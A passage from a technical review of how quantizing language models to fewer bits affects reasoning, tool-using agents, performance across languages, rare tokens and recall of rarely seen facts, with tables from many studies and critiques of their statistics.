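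Lotfi and colleagues then compared the two models' probabilities token by token. The probabilities differed most where the original model was uncertain, and on words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" that open a new line of thought. Those for mathematical symbols hardly differed. *ReQAT* (2026) describes a related effect in 4-bit floating point, where rounding lowers the probability of the model's first choice and can replace it with another token at uncertain turning points.

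Making 50 of these hesitation words less likely shortened solutions by 12% to 23% on average, usually without lowering accuracy, and removed up to 58% of the abandoned answers. A model whose score recovers this way could still do the mathematics but had become worse at stopping at the right point. The damage can be greater at 2 bits, where *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some models stay close to their originals while others fail to finish their reasoning.

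### Is reasoning the most sensitive ability?

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, tried to answer this with one formula for several abilities. They made GPTQ copies of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varied the settings, and fitted

−ln(a) = A · N^α · (log₂ B)^β · (log₂ C)^γ · G^δ

where a is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, N is the number of parameters, B the bit width, C the number of sample texts that guide the rounding, and G the number of weights that share a step size. A is a constant. The exponent β measures sensitivity to bit width, and a more negative value means greater sensitivity. The table gives β with 95% confidence intervals, including a smaller check on Llama-3 models:

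| Ability | Qwen3 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −1.356 (−1.523 to −1.189) | −1.645 (−1.911 to −1.379) |
| Recall of facts | −0.964 (−1.078 to −0.849) | −1.596 (−1.756 to −1.437) |
| Application of knowledge | −0.982 (−1.102 to −0.863) | −1.462 (−1.655 to −1.268) |

Under the Qwen3 exponents, a rescaled accuracy a of 60% at 4 bits falls to about 50% at 3 bits for reasoning and about 53% for recall. Going from 4 to 3 bits multiplies −ln(a) by (2 / 1.585)^1.356 ≈ 1.37 for reasoning and by 1.25 for recall. Reasoning is more sensitive by this measure, but only by about 3 points.

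In the Llama-3 models, the order is the same at the top, but the intervals overlap so much that reasoning and recall are practically tied. The formula also mainly compares 3 and 4 bits, since the fit includes only one 8-bit copy of each model. The researchers had to treat the 2-bit results separately. At 2 bits, finer step sizes and more sample text restored recall and application, but not reasoning, in models with at least 4 billion parameters.

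Zhou and colleagues argue that reasoning is sensitive to quantization because errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. Their tests provide little evidence for this, because four of the five they class as reasoning are multiple-choice, and only GSM8K requires a written solution. The exponents may instead reflect harder questions with smaller margins between the options.

### Agents that write code and call tools

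Agents are a more demanding test of accumulated error because they act, read the result and act again. But unlike a model working alone, they also get signs that something went wrong, such as a failed program or an error message.

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four coding models 115 competition problems and a tool for running Python, with three attempts at each problem. They compared each original model with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies and found no statistically significant loss. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The original solved the problem in 13.9% of attempts and the AWQ copy in 10.7% (p = 0.051), a relative drop of nearly a quarter.

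The paired results hint at a real loss in the Qwen models. In all six comparisons, the original solved more problems that its copy missed than the copy solved that the original missed, 68 against 29 in total. The fourth model, Devstral, showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, 15 against 23.

How the models succeeded changed much more. The original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 17 attempts without running its code and in 10 after running it. Its AWQ copy succeeded in none without running the code and in 25 after running it, though both averaged almost the same number of runs per problem. Running the code may have let the copy repair programs that would otherwise have failed, so a test that didn't allow this might have shown a larger loss.

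A study of customer-service agents shows directly how an environment can hide such damage. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same open models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, with 456 conversations for each setting. No final score changed significantly across ten combinations of model and task, but in two of them the 4-bit agents made significantly more mistakes.

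The worst case was Gemma-4-31B on telephone support. Its score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4% after quantization, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Almost all of these calls were for actions that only the customer could take, such as switching on airplane mode. The original model made the same kind of mistake, and all but 3 of the quantized copy's 1,646 such calls named tools that the original had also wrongly called. The rate did not rise at 8 bits.

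Both versions still completed the task in 55% of conversations with at least one failed call. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, which is enough to absorb most of the 4-bit agent's extra failures. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores with a limit of two, the 4-bit agent fell 16.7 points behind. They projected this gap from the recorded conversations and did not rerun the agents under the stricter limit. Recovery also took more work, as the 4-bit agent made 29% more tool calls per conversation.

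This damage varied by model and could be offset by prompting. Qwen-3.6-27B, which almost never called a wrong tool at 16 bits, showed no significant change at 4 bits. When the researchers prompted the 4-bit Gemma to diagnose each failed call and reminded it of its tools, its score rose to 71.3%, above the 68.9% that the original model reached with the same help.

All of these agents used weight-only quantization. *Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 4-bit arithmetic and reports notable losses when agents use NVFP4 for both weights and activations throughout. Agents keep most of their performance if they process input in NVFP4 but generate output in 16 bits. The proposed explanation is that errors in processing the input cannot change its text, whereas a wrong output token becomes part of the context for every later token. An agent's input can be tens or hundreds of times longer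 than its output, so most of its multiplications can still be 4-bit.

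## Tests across languages, by automatic scores and human raters

At 4 bits, quantization usually harms performance slightly more in other languages than in English. In small models at 3 bits or fewer, the gap can be much larger. In the best-known study, the damage to Japanese seemed nearly ten times as large in human ratings as in automatic tests, but that comparison mixes two different units and rests on 150 prompts. Large models quantized with good methods lose little at 4 bits, even in languages that were rare in their training data. In other cases, some of the loss comes from using English text to guide the rounding, rather than from low precision itself.

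### Automatic scores in more than 20 languages

In the founding study, Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested four of the company's multilingual models: Command R+ with 103 billion parameters, Command R with 35 billion, and two Aya 23 models with 35 and 8 billion. They tested the Command models in ten languages, using a machine-translated MMLU, the arithmetic problems of MGSM (a translation of part of GSM8K), translation into and out of English, and a check that the model replies in the language the user wants. The Aya tests covered 23 languages.

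The table shows the average change for the Command models as a percentage of the original score. The Latin-script languages are French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and the others are Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Arithmetic problems were available in only five of these nine, so the last two columns cover fewer languages.

| Model and copy | Latin script | Other scripts | Latin script, with arithmetic | Other scripts, with arithmetic |
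|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103B, 8-bit weights | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 103B, W8A8 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 103B, 4-bit weights, step size per group | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 103B, 4-bit weights, step size per column | −0.7 | −1.9 | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| 35B, 4-bit weights, step size per group | −0.4 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −3.9 |

Languages in non-Latin scripts lose more than Latin-script languages in every 4-bit comparison. The figures people usually quote, losses of 0.7% for Latin scripts and 1.9% for the others, come from a cruder method that uses one step size per column. With one step size per group, which is normal practice at 4 bits, the gap on the same tests is 0.3 points. The 8-billion-parameter Aya model at 4 bits lost 3.0% on Latin-script languages and 3.7% on the others.

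Scores fell most on arithmetic. Quantizing the 35-billion-parameter Command model to 4 bits lowered its average score in the five languages other than English from 49.8 to 43.3, a relative loss of 13.1%. Its English score fell only from 58.5 to 57.2, or 2.2%. Each language has 250 problems, so a single score has a standard error of about 3 points, but all five non-English scores fell, by 4.5 to 9.4 points. German lost the most points and Japanese the fewest, so a non-Latin script did not predict a larger loss. W8A8 lowered the same five scores by 2.7 points on average and left the English score unchanged.

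This pattern doesn't hold for the larger, 103-billion-parameter model, which lost 4.4% of its arithmetic score in English and 3.0% in the other languages when quantized to 4 bits with a step size per group.

### What the human raters preferred

Marchisio and colleagues also asked people to judge the largest model's replies. Native-level speakers of five languages saw a prompt with two replies, one from the original and one from a quantized copy, and chose the better one. There were 150 prompts from a difficult in-house set and 150 from an easier public set called Dolly. The table gives the quantized copy's win rate, where 50% means that raters had no preference:

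| Prompts and copy | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 8-bit weights | 46.3 | 50.3 | 53.7 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| Difficult, W8A8 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 49.2 |
| Difficult, 4-bit weights | 41.7 | 47.7 | 42.0 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 45.1 |
| Dolly, 8-bit weights | 50.3 | 47.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Dolly, W8A8 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
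| Dolly, 4-bit weights | 45.3 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.4 |

The study's best-known claim is that a 1.7% drop in Japanese on automatic tests corresponds to a 16% drop according to human raters. The 16% comes from the win rate of 42.0% on the difficult prompts, rescaled so that 50% counts as zero:

(42.0 − 50) / 50 = −16%

This is a different unit from a loss of accuracy, because a win rate measures how often raters prefer one reply, not how much better it is. If every reply from a copy were slightly worse and raters always noticed, its win rate would be 0% and its rescaled drop 100%, even if it still answered every factual question correctly. So the two figures can't show that automatic tests underestimate the damage by a factor of ten.

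The 1.7% drop in automatic scores is also an average that includes a much larger drop on one test. Scores fell 7.9% on Japanese arithmetic and 2.5% on the translated MMLU, rose 2.6% on translation into Japanese, and fell slightly on the remaining tests.

The second weakness is the sample size. A win rate of 42% from 150 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points, which the rescaling doubles to 16%. The Japanese result is therefore compatible with anything from no drop to a 32% drop. Ties would narrow this range slightly. The published rates include half-wins (41.7% is 62.5 out of 150), which fits the rule in Cohere's later report *Command A* (2025) that a tie counts as half a win. That report's comparisons use 800 prompts, enough to cut the rescaled margin to about 7%.

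Other results in the table show how large the noise is. On the same rescaled measure, Japanese raters favored the copy with 8-bit weights by 7% on the difficult prompts and 12% on Dolly, although such mild rounding is unlikely to improve a model. They also slightly preferred the 4-bit copy on Dolly. Only two of the thirty comparisons reach 16%, roughly the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

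People do still seem to prefer the original to the 4-bit copy, but the effect is smaller, at about 54 to 46. Nine of the 4-bit copy's ten win rates are below 50%, and all ten average 46.2% over 1,500 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The true margin is somewhat wider, because raters in different languages judged translations of the same prompts. The two 8-bit copies average 49.3% and 48.7%, which is too close to 50% to show a difference. The ratings show no sign of a language gap, since the 4-bit copy won 45.7% of comparisons in English and 46.4% in the other four languages.

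Two automatic judges, GPT-4 and a model trained to predict human preferences, compared the same replies in the four languages other than English. They often disagreed. On the difficult Japanese prompts, the 4-bit copy's win rate was 42.4% according to GPT-4 and exactly 50% according to the other judge. The cruder copy with one step size per column, which no people rated, lost in every language under both judges, with average win rates of 37% and 39%.

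### Small models at 3 and 4 bits

Language gaps are much larger when small models have only 3 bits per weight. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, used GPTQ to round two models with about 3 billion parameters, guided by 128 samples of English text. The table shows how many times higher the 3-bit copy's perplexity was than the original's on web text, and how much of the increase a later correction removed:

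| Language | Increase, Qwen2.5-3B | Increase, Llama-3.2-3B | Removed, Qwen | Removed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35× | 1.39× | | |
| Spanish | 1.60× | 1.66× | 36% | 52% |
| French | 1.64× | 1.71× | 38% | 54% |
| Russian | 2.12× | 2.39× | 57% | 72% |
| Chinese | 2.39× | 2.89× | 71% | 76% |
| Hindi | 2.73× | 2.14× | 83% | 69% |
| Japanese | 3.04× | 2.79× | 70% | 73% |
| Korean | 3.49× | 3.00× | 75% | 77% |
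| Arabic | 4.37× | 3.65× | 79% | 80% |

An increase of 4.37 times means that the Qwen copy typically gives the actual next Arabic token 23% of the probability that the original gave it. The figure for English is 74%.

Accuracy fell more evenly across languages. On a multilingual version of MMLU with about 14,000 questions per language, scores dropped from 64.7 for the original Qwen model to 41.8 for the copy in English, from 52.1 to 30.7 in Japanese, and from 50.0 to 28.1 in Korean. Each language lost 21 to 23 points, but random guessing would score 25, so the Korean score fell nearly to chance. Korean lost 88% of the original's lead over guessing and Japanese lost 79%. English lost less, but still more than half (58%).

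Thomas then repaired the copies without changing their rounded weights W. For each language, the correction adds a small trained term to the output of nearly every layer's matrix multiplications:

y = Wx + (1/r) · ABx

Here x is the layer's input, and A and B are thin matrices whose product has rank r = 2. They add 0.12% to the number of parameters. Training them took under 20 minutes per language on one GPU, with 256 samples of text. That little training could hardly teach a model Arabic, so the model had probably kept much of its ability to predict Arabic text after the rounding.

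The correction recovered only part of the loss. It lowered Qwen's Arabic perplexity from 34.9 to 13.7, which is still 1.7 times the original 8.0 and a larger increase than in English without any correction. It recovered only 28% of the accuracy that Qwen lost in the other languages and 17% of what Llama lost. Thomas did not give the unquantized models the same extra training, so some of the improvement in perplexity may come from adaptation to web text. A single correction trained on a mixture of four languages worked almost as well as a separate one for each language, removing 64.6% of the increase in perplexity on average, compared with 65.4%.

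Applying the correction to only the first half of Llama's layers improved perplexity further but reduced the recovered accuracy from 17% to 9.5%, so perplexity is a poor guide to how much ability a repair restores.

Small models also lose accuracy unevenly across languages at 4 bits, and script alone doesn't explain the differences. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in eight languages on a translated version of MMLU-Pro. Under NF4, Gemma 4 E4B lost 4.3 points in English, 3.9 in Hindi and 11.4 in Arabic. The smaller E2B lost 4.9 in English but only 0.7 in Arabic and 0.1 in Chinese. Qwen 3.5 4B gained slightly in English and Russian but lost 3.6 points in Chinese and 7.0 in Swahili.

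Some of the most extreme scores reflect replies in the wrong format. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi before any quantization, though guessing among the ten options would score 10%. Soualhi found that models scoring below the guessing rate were writing something other than an answer letter. The largest reported loss, from 23.6% to 7.5% for Qwen 3.5 2B in Russian, also ends below that rate, so it probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Soualhi had switched off the models' written reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped them recover.

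### A 70-billion-parameter model with little loss

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) tested a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. They quantized it with llama.cpp, the program behind the GGUF format. The program runs the model on a sample text, estimates how much each weight affects the result, and rounds the important weights more accurately. The sample text is usually English, which might protect English at the expense of other languages, but they found no evidence that using English text harms performance in another language.

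To check this, Borgersen and Goodwin made copies guided by English, Norwegian and Malayalam sample text, at nominal widths of 4, 3 and 2 bits, and tested them all in English and Norwegian. Norwegian sample text did not improve the Norwegian scores. The smallest p-value on the multiple-choice questions was 0.24, and no difference on the free-form questions was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

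The study is narrower than its title suggests. It compares copies whose rounding was guided by different texts, but does not test whether rounding itself hurts Norwegian more than English. Norwegian is also an easy case because it is related to English and uses the same script, and the study included no questions in Malayalam. The multiple-choice answers had to be a single token, which prevents a damaged model from failing in other ways. Judging by its size, the "2-bit" file holds about 2.8 bits per weight.

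Translation tests of the same model help to explain why other studies found more harm. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five models in 55 languages. They scored the translations with COMET, a program trained to predict human ratings. The table shows Llama-3.3-70B translating from English:

| Copy | French | Japanese | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
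|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 67.5 |
| 4-bit GGUF | 80.9 | 85.4 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 81.9 | 79.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| 2-bit GGUF | 79.8 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 63.2 | 58.7 |
| 2-bit AutoRound | 78.7 | 81.7 | 75.5 | 68.4 | 54.0 | 41.8 |

AutoRound trains the rounding decisions on sample text. The 4-bit GGUF copy stays within half a point of the original in all six languages, even though French is the only one that Meta, Llama's maker, officially supports. At 2 bits, French loses 1.2 points and Zulu loses 8.8. A test in Norwegian could easily miss that kind of loss.

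The loss also depends on model size. The 2-bit GGUF copy of Qwen3-8B lost 1.6 points in French and 17.3 in Malayalam, while the Llama copy lost 4.4 in Malayalam. The quantization method matters too, even at the same bit width. In translation from Zulu into English, the 4-bit Llama copy made with NF4 lost 6.2 points, and the one made with GGUF lost 0.6.

Marie and Fujita warn that COMET scores are not comparable across languages, and that COMET can give high marks to text that is not a translation. One 2-bit copy of a tiny Qwen model even gained 3.9 COMET points in Zulu. The ranking of copies within a language is therefore more reliable than the exact difference between Zulu and French.

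These differences reconcile most of the findings. Thomas used small models, 3 bits and GPTQ calibrated on English text, all of which make large gaps between languages more likely. Borgersen and Goodwin used a large model, a gentler method and an easy second language. The 4-bit GGUF result is more informative for a precision discount, because it shows that a large model can store even its weaker languages in fewer than 5 bits per weight, though it is not evidence about 4-bit arithmetic.

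### Rounding guided by English text

English sample text can do real harm under GPTQ. For a weight matrix W, the method looks for a rounded matrix Ŵ that keeps the output error small on the sample inputs x:

minimize Σ ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖²

If the samples are all in English, patterns that occur only in other languages count for little in the sum. GPTQ can then reduce the error on English by adjusting weights in ways that increase the error on other languages.

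Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, keeping the amount of sample text fixed and changing only its language. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia as a multiple of the original's, calculated from their results:

| Rounding | English | French | Chinese | Swahili | Igbo | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no sample text | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
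| GPTQ, English text | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| GPTQ, text in ten languages | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.30 |

GPTQ did worse than plain rounding in every language shown except English when it was calibrated on English text, but better in all ten languages when it was calibrated on equal amounts of text from each. With the ten-language text, performance dropped no more in French and Swahili than in English, and only slightly more in Chinese. Average perplexity over the ten languages fell from 21.6 to 18.1, and English also improved slightly.

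Matching the sample text to the language does not always help. When GPTQ used Swahili text, the model's perplexity on Swahili worsened from 8.7 to 9.6. Chimoto and colleagues suggest that their Swahili sample produced too narrow a range of activations and missed the extreme values that occur in ordinary use. The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on perplexity. On a multilingual MMLU, sample text in ten languages raised average accuracy from 48.9 to 50.2, a difference within the margin of error.

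Other methods depend less on the sample text. AWQ's average perplexity varied by less than half a point across all the texts, because it found the same important channels in every language and only scaled them differently. In Marie and Fujita's tests of GGUF, replacing English sample text with Bengali did not change the 4-bit copy's score for translation into Bengali, but raised the 2-bit copy's by 3.1 points. For translation out of Bengali, their published scores rose by 1.9 points at 4 bits and fell by 0.8 at 2 bits, which contradicts their description of a benefit only at 2 bits.

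### Too little training data

Sample text cannot explain the whole gap. Igbo and Hausa still do worse than English when the sample text covers ten languages, and also under plain rounding, which uses no sample text. NF4 uses none either, yet the losses in Soualhi's small models were uneven.

Igbo and Hausa are written in the Latin alphabet, which suggests that scarce training data matters more than script. Marchisio and colleagues found some support for this. Cohere does not publish its models' training data, so the researchers instead used the amount of text in each language in a large public web collection. For the 103-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights, this amount accounted for 24% of the variation in losses between languages, rising to 63% for the cruder 4-bit copy.

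That correlation covers only nine languages, and those with non-Latin scripts also tend to have less text. Japanese and Italian allow a closer comparison because the collection holds almost the same amount of each, 164 gigabytes of Japanese and 162 of Italian. Under the cruder 4-bit rounding, Japanese lost 1.4% and Italian 1.2%. Korean, with only 26 gigabytes, lost 2.9%.

A likely reason is that a model with little training in a language is less certain in it, so its top choice leads the next by a smaller margin and rounding changes more of its choices. Factors other than language also matter. On long inputs, for example, a single model accounted for most of one apparent language effect.

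### Tokens that a model can no longer produce

Scarce training also affects the model's last layer, where rounding can erase the difference between rare tokens. This output layer holds a row of numbers w for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by its final internal state h and ranks the token with the highest score w · h first.

If two rare tokens have the rows (0.31, 0.02) and (0.29, −0.01), rounding with a step size of 0.1 turns both rows into (0.3, 0.0). The two tokens then always get the same score, so neither can be the model's sole first choice. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, calls such tokens silenced. A token is also silenced if its row lies among the others so that, for any input, some other token scores at least as high. The model can still produce a silenced token when it samples at random, but not when it always picks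 the only token with the highest score.

Pappalardo counted the tokens that several models could no longer reach after plain rounding. At 8 bits, Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 834, including 550 Thai, 89 Chinese, 12 Latin and 130 unused padding tokens. Across all the settings tested, down to 2 bits, it lost 27% of its Korean tokens, 23% of its Thai tokens and 0.3% of its Latin tokens in at least one setting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 264 tokens at 8 bits, but 235 of them were reserved for special purposes rather than ordinary text.

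The silenced Qwen tokens have unusually short rows, with a median length of 0.31 compared with 0.46 for the rest. About 1,400 such rows were already packed closely together before quantization. The usual explanation is that these tokens rarely appeared in training, so training rarely adjusted their rows. The result may be specific to Qwen's vocabulary, the only strongly multilingual one in the study. It also varies with model size, since Qwen2.5-7B newly lost 298 tokens at 8 bits and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost none.

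At 8 bits, the loss appears to be harmless in ordinary text. Pappalardo searched Wikipedia articles in 34 languages and never found a silenced token in use, because the tokenizer writes the same words with other tokens. The Thai reading comprehension score did not fall either. It rose from 32.1% to 35.3%, although both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The clearest harm was in a 3-bit copy of GPT-2, an old and small model, which could no longer produce some digits, though plain rounding had already ruined that model's perplexity at 4 bits. Keeping the output layer at 16 bits, as AWQ does, can prevent new losses of this kind, but GGUF files usually round that layer.

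## Tests of rarely seen facts

Quantized models lose rarely seen facts sooner than common ones. In the most detailed study, rounding activations to 4 bits raised perplexity by 6% to 16% and lowered accuracy on factual questions by 10% to 23%. In three of the four models, facts that no other tested model knew disappeared six to eight times as often as facts that all of them knew. But the order of the quantized copies by perplexity almost perfectly matched their order by how much they had lost. Better rounding halved the loss in one model. Larger models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations mostly lost only a few points. In a test of written biographies, the biggest drop was for famous people.

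### Answering from memory

A closed-book question gives the model no text to consult and no options to choose from, so the model must answer from its weights. This is a stricter test than MMLU, where a model may recognize an answer it could not have produced.

The suspicion that compression damages unusual cases first predates today's language models. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that compressed image classifiers kept nearly the same overall accuracy but behaved quite differently on a narrow subset of images. In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) examined how compression affects the knowledge stored in language models.

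Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, asked four small models 2,000 closed-book questions, half from TriviaQA and half from NQ-Open, a set of questions typed into a search engine. They applied QuaRot's rotation to spread out the large values, then rounded the inputs to every weight matrix to 4 bits. They multiplied each token's usual 4-bit step size by a clipping ratio, α, of at most 1. An α of 0.7 makes the step 30% smaller but cuts the largest values down to the top code. For each model they used the α that gave the lowest perplexity.

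The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. A4 means 4-bit activations with 16-bit weights. For W4A4, GPTQ rounded the weights to 4 bits too.

| Model | Perplexity rise, A4 / W4A4 | TriviaQA, 16-bit | A4 | W4A4 | NQ-Open, 16-bit | A4 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7% / 12% | 56.2 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 21.5 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% / 20% | 35.5 | 29.6 | 26.1 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
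| Qwen3-4B | 10% / 13% | 47.3 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 22.4 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6% / 9% | 53.4 | 45.9 | 44.1 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |

With 4-bit activations, accuracy fell by 10% to 17% of its original value on TriviaQA and by 11% to 23% on NQ-Open. Under W4A4, the setting closest to 4-bit arithmetic, it fell by 17% to 26% on TriviaQA and by 25% to 39% on NQ-Open.

The same 4-bit activations lowered scores by only 1% to 4% on CoQA, where a short passage contains the answer, so the models could still find answers in text they were given. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) notes that well-known subjects dominate Natural Questions, the collection behind NQ-Open, so the NQ-Open averages probably understate the loss of rarer facts.

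### Two kinds of percentage

The 6% to 16% rise in perplexity and the 10% to 23% fall in accuracy should be compared with care, because they are in different units and there is no mathematical reason to choose these two measures over others. For example, Llama's 7% rise in perplexity is also a rise of about 3% in its average negative log-probability per token, from 2.06 to 2.12. Its 10% fall in right answers on TriviaQA is also a 13% rise in wrong ones.

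The comparison also depends on how severe the damage is, because perplexity has no upper limit and accuracy can't fall below zero. When the researchers deliberately chose a poor α of 0.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity rose by 51% and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 33%, so by this comparison perplexity overstated the loss.

A cleaner test compares two disturbed copies of one model with nearly equal perplexity. Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B's activations to 4 bits without clipping gave a perplexity of 8.84 and lowered its TriviaQA score by 11.6 points. Random noise of the same overall size gave a perplexity of 8.94 but lowered the score by 36.1 points, about three times as much. *Linger and Lose* (2026), a study of low-bit training, also reports that stored facts can disappear while the loss penalty stays small.

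Perplexity was much better at ranking quantized copies of the same model. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared 18 quantized settings in pairs, each within one model, and checked whether the copy with higher perplexity had also lost more closed-book accuracy. It had in 33 of 34 pairs (97%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 100%). Perplexity also ordered 21 of 23 pairs correctly on questions about long documents and 27 of 29 on CoQA. Accuracy at looking up random tokens in a short list, a test designed to expose quantization damage, ordered only 27 of the 34 closed-book pairs correctly. Some pairs were probably easy to order because the settings included deliberately poor ones.

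Perplexity is mostly reliable for choosing between two ways of quantizing the same model, but it is a poor guide to how much the chosen copy has lost, which is what a precision discount depends on.

MMLU showed more of the damage. With 4-bit activations, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 56.5 to 53.6, Qwen3-1.7B from 62.7 to 57.5 and Gemma-2-2B from 53.1 to 49.8. Guessing would score 25, so the models lost 9%, 14% and 12% of their lead over guessing, close to the 10%, 17% and 14% they lost on TriviaQA. Anyone who corrected for guessing would therefore have seen most of these three models' relative loss on a standard benchmark. The exception was a less carefully rotated copy of Qwen3-4B, which lost 13% by this measure and 26% on TriviaQA.

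### Which facts disappear

Under its best 4-bit setting, each model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before quantization, and got 44 to 58 right that it had answered incorrectly. If losses and gains were equally likely, about 200 changed answers would typically leave a gap of 14 between them. The actual gaps were about 90 to 113. Under harsher settings, there were 3 to 17 times as many losses as gains.

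Sathyanarayanan and Xu take this imbalance as a sign that quantization removes knowledge rather than just reshuffling answers. The inference is weaker here than it would be on a multiple-choice test. A random change nearly always spoils a right answer but rarely corrects a wrong one, because almost any other name or date is also wrong. Noise alone would therefore produce more losses than gains. Either way, the quantized model answers fewer questions correctly, so the skeptic's point about balanced flips on multiple-choice tests doesn't apply.

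To see which facts were fragile, the researchers counted how many of the other three full-precision models answered each question correctly. On questions that none of them answered correctly, the quantized model lost 43% to 51% of its right answers. On questions that all three answered correctly, it lost only 6% to 9%. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with losses of 43% and 19%, and the 43% is based on only 18 right answers. Different quantization settings tended to lose right answers to the same questions, with an overlap 1.1 to 2.6 times what independent losses would produce.

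To check whether low confidence explained the loss of rarely known facts, the researchers measured the probability each original model gave to the accepted answer. Among answers with similar confidence, the models lost 38% to 56% of those that no other model knew and 9% to 12% of those that all three others knew. In a regression that included both confidence and the number of other models that knew the answer, each additional model multiplied the odds of loss by 0.46. The odds were therefore about ten times higher for a fact no other model knew than for one all three knew, and confidence added almost nothing to the prediction.

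This is good evidence against the simplest version of the skeptic's explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The confidence measure was rough. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the measure was higher for the right one only 70% to 75% of the time. An answer that only one model gets right is also more likely to be a lucky guess, which any small disturbance could change. And the number of models that answer correctly about a fact is only an indirect measure of how often the fact appeared in their training data.

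### Rounding error against random noise

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also asked whether rounding does anything that random noise would not. Write Q(h) for the rounded version of an input h, and ε = Q(h) − h for the error. A standard approximation gives the resulting rise in the model's loss as

ΔL ≈ Σ Fⱼ · εⱼ²

where Fⱼ is the sensitivity of the loss to the j-th value. Each error enters as a square, so its sign should not matter. If the approximation holds, any other error of the same size should do the same damage.

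They tested this by replacing the real error with two kinds of noise. *Gaussian noise* is drawn at random from a bell curve and has the same average power as the real error. *Sign noise* keeps the exact size of each error but randomizes its sign.

The approximation fails badly when one value is much larger than the rest. Suppose an input contains one value of 7.0 and a thousand values of 0.4. At 4 bits the step size is 1.0, so every 0.4 rounds to zero, an error of −0.4. Sign noise has errors of the same size, but it turns about half of the small values into 0 and the other half into 0.8, so their sum stays close to 400. A later calculation that adds up the small values therefore gets nearly the right total with sign noise, but zero with real rounding.

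Something similar happens in actual models. In one set of experiments, researchers disturbed the activations at a single point in each network and tested the model on a copying task that required repeating the token that had followed the current one earlier in the text. Rounding them to 3 bits left 0.1% of the original accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same size left 68% and sign noise left 70%.

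They then rounded the inputs throughout the network to 6 bits without rotating them first. Gaussian noise did only 54% as much damage to copying as real rounding in Llama-3.2-3B, and 47% as much in Qwen3-1.7B. To test the effect of deleting small values alone, they zeroed the values that rounding would have zeroed and left the others exact. This did 66% as much damage to copying as real rounding in Llama and 53% as much in Qwen. At 4 bits without rotation, both models were unusable.

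Rotation removes most of this problem. The *crest factor*, the ratio of the largest value in an input to the root-mean-square value, was typically 7 to 47 before rotation. A full rotation lowered it to between 3.5 and 3.9, about what a bell curve would produce. Before rotation, 93% to 98% of values in the most extreme layer inputs rounded to zero at 4 bits, and these values carried 19% to 31% of the signal's energy. After a full rotation, 19% to 22% rounded to zero, and these carried only 0.5%. Gaussian noise then damaged copying 81% to 121% as much as rounding did.

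For stored facts, rotated rounding was actually the milder disturbance. The table shows how many closed-book answers two models lost with rotated, unclipped 4-bit activations and with noise of equal size:

| Model | Right at 16 bits | Lost to rounding | Lost to sign noise | Lost to Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 777 | 227 | 242 | 506 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 499 | 211 | 226 | 247 |

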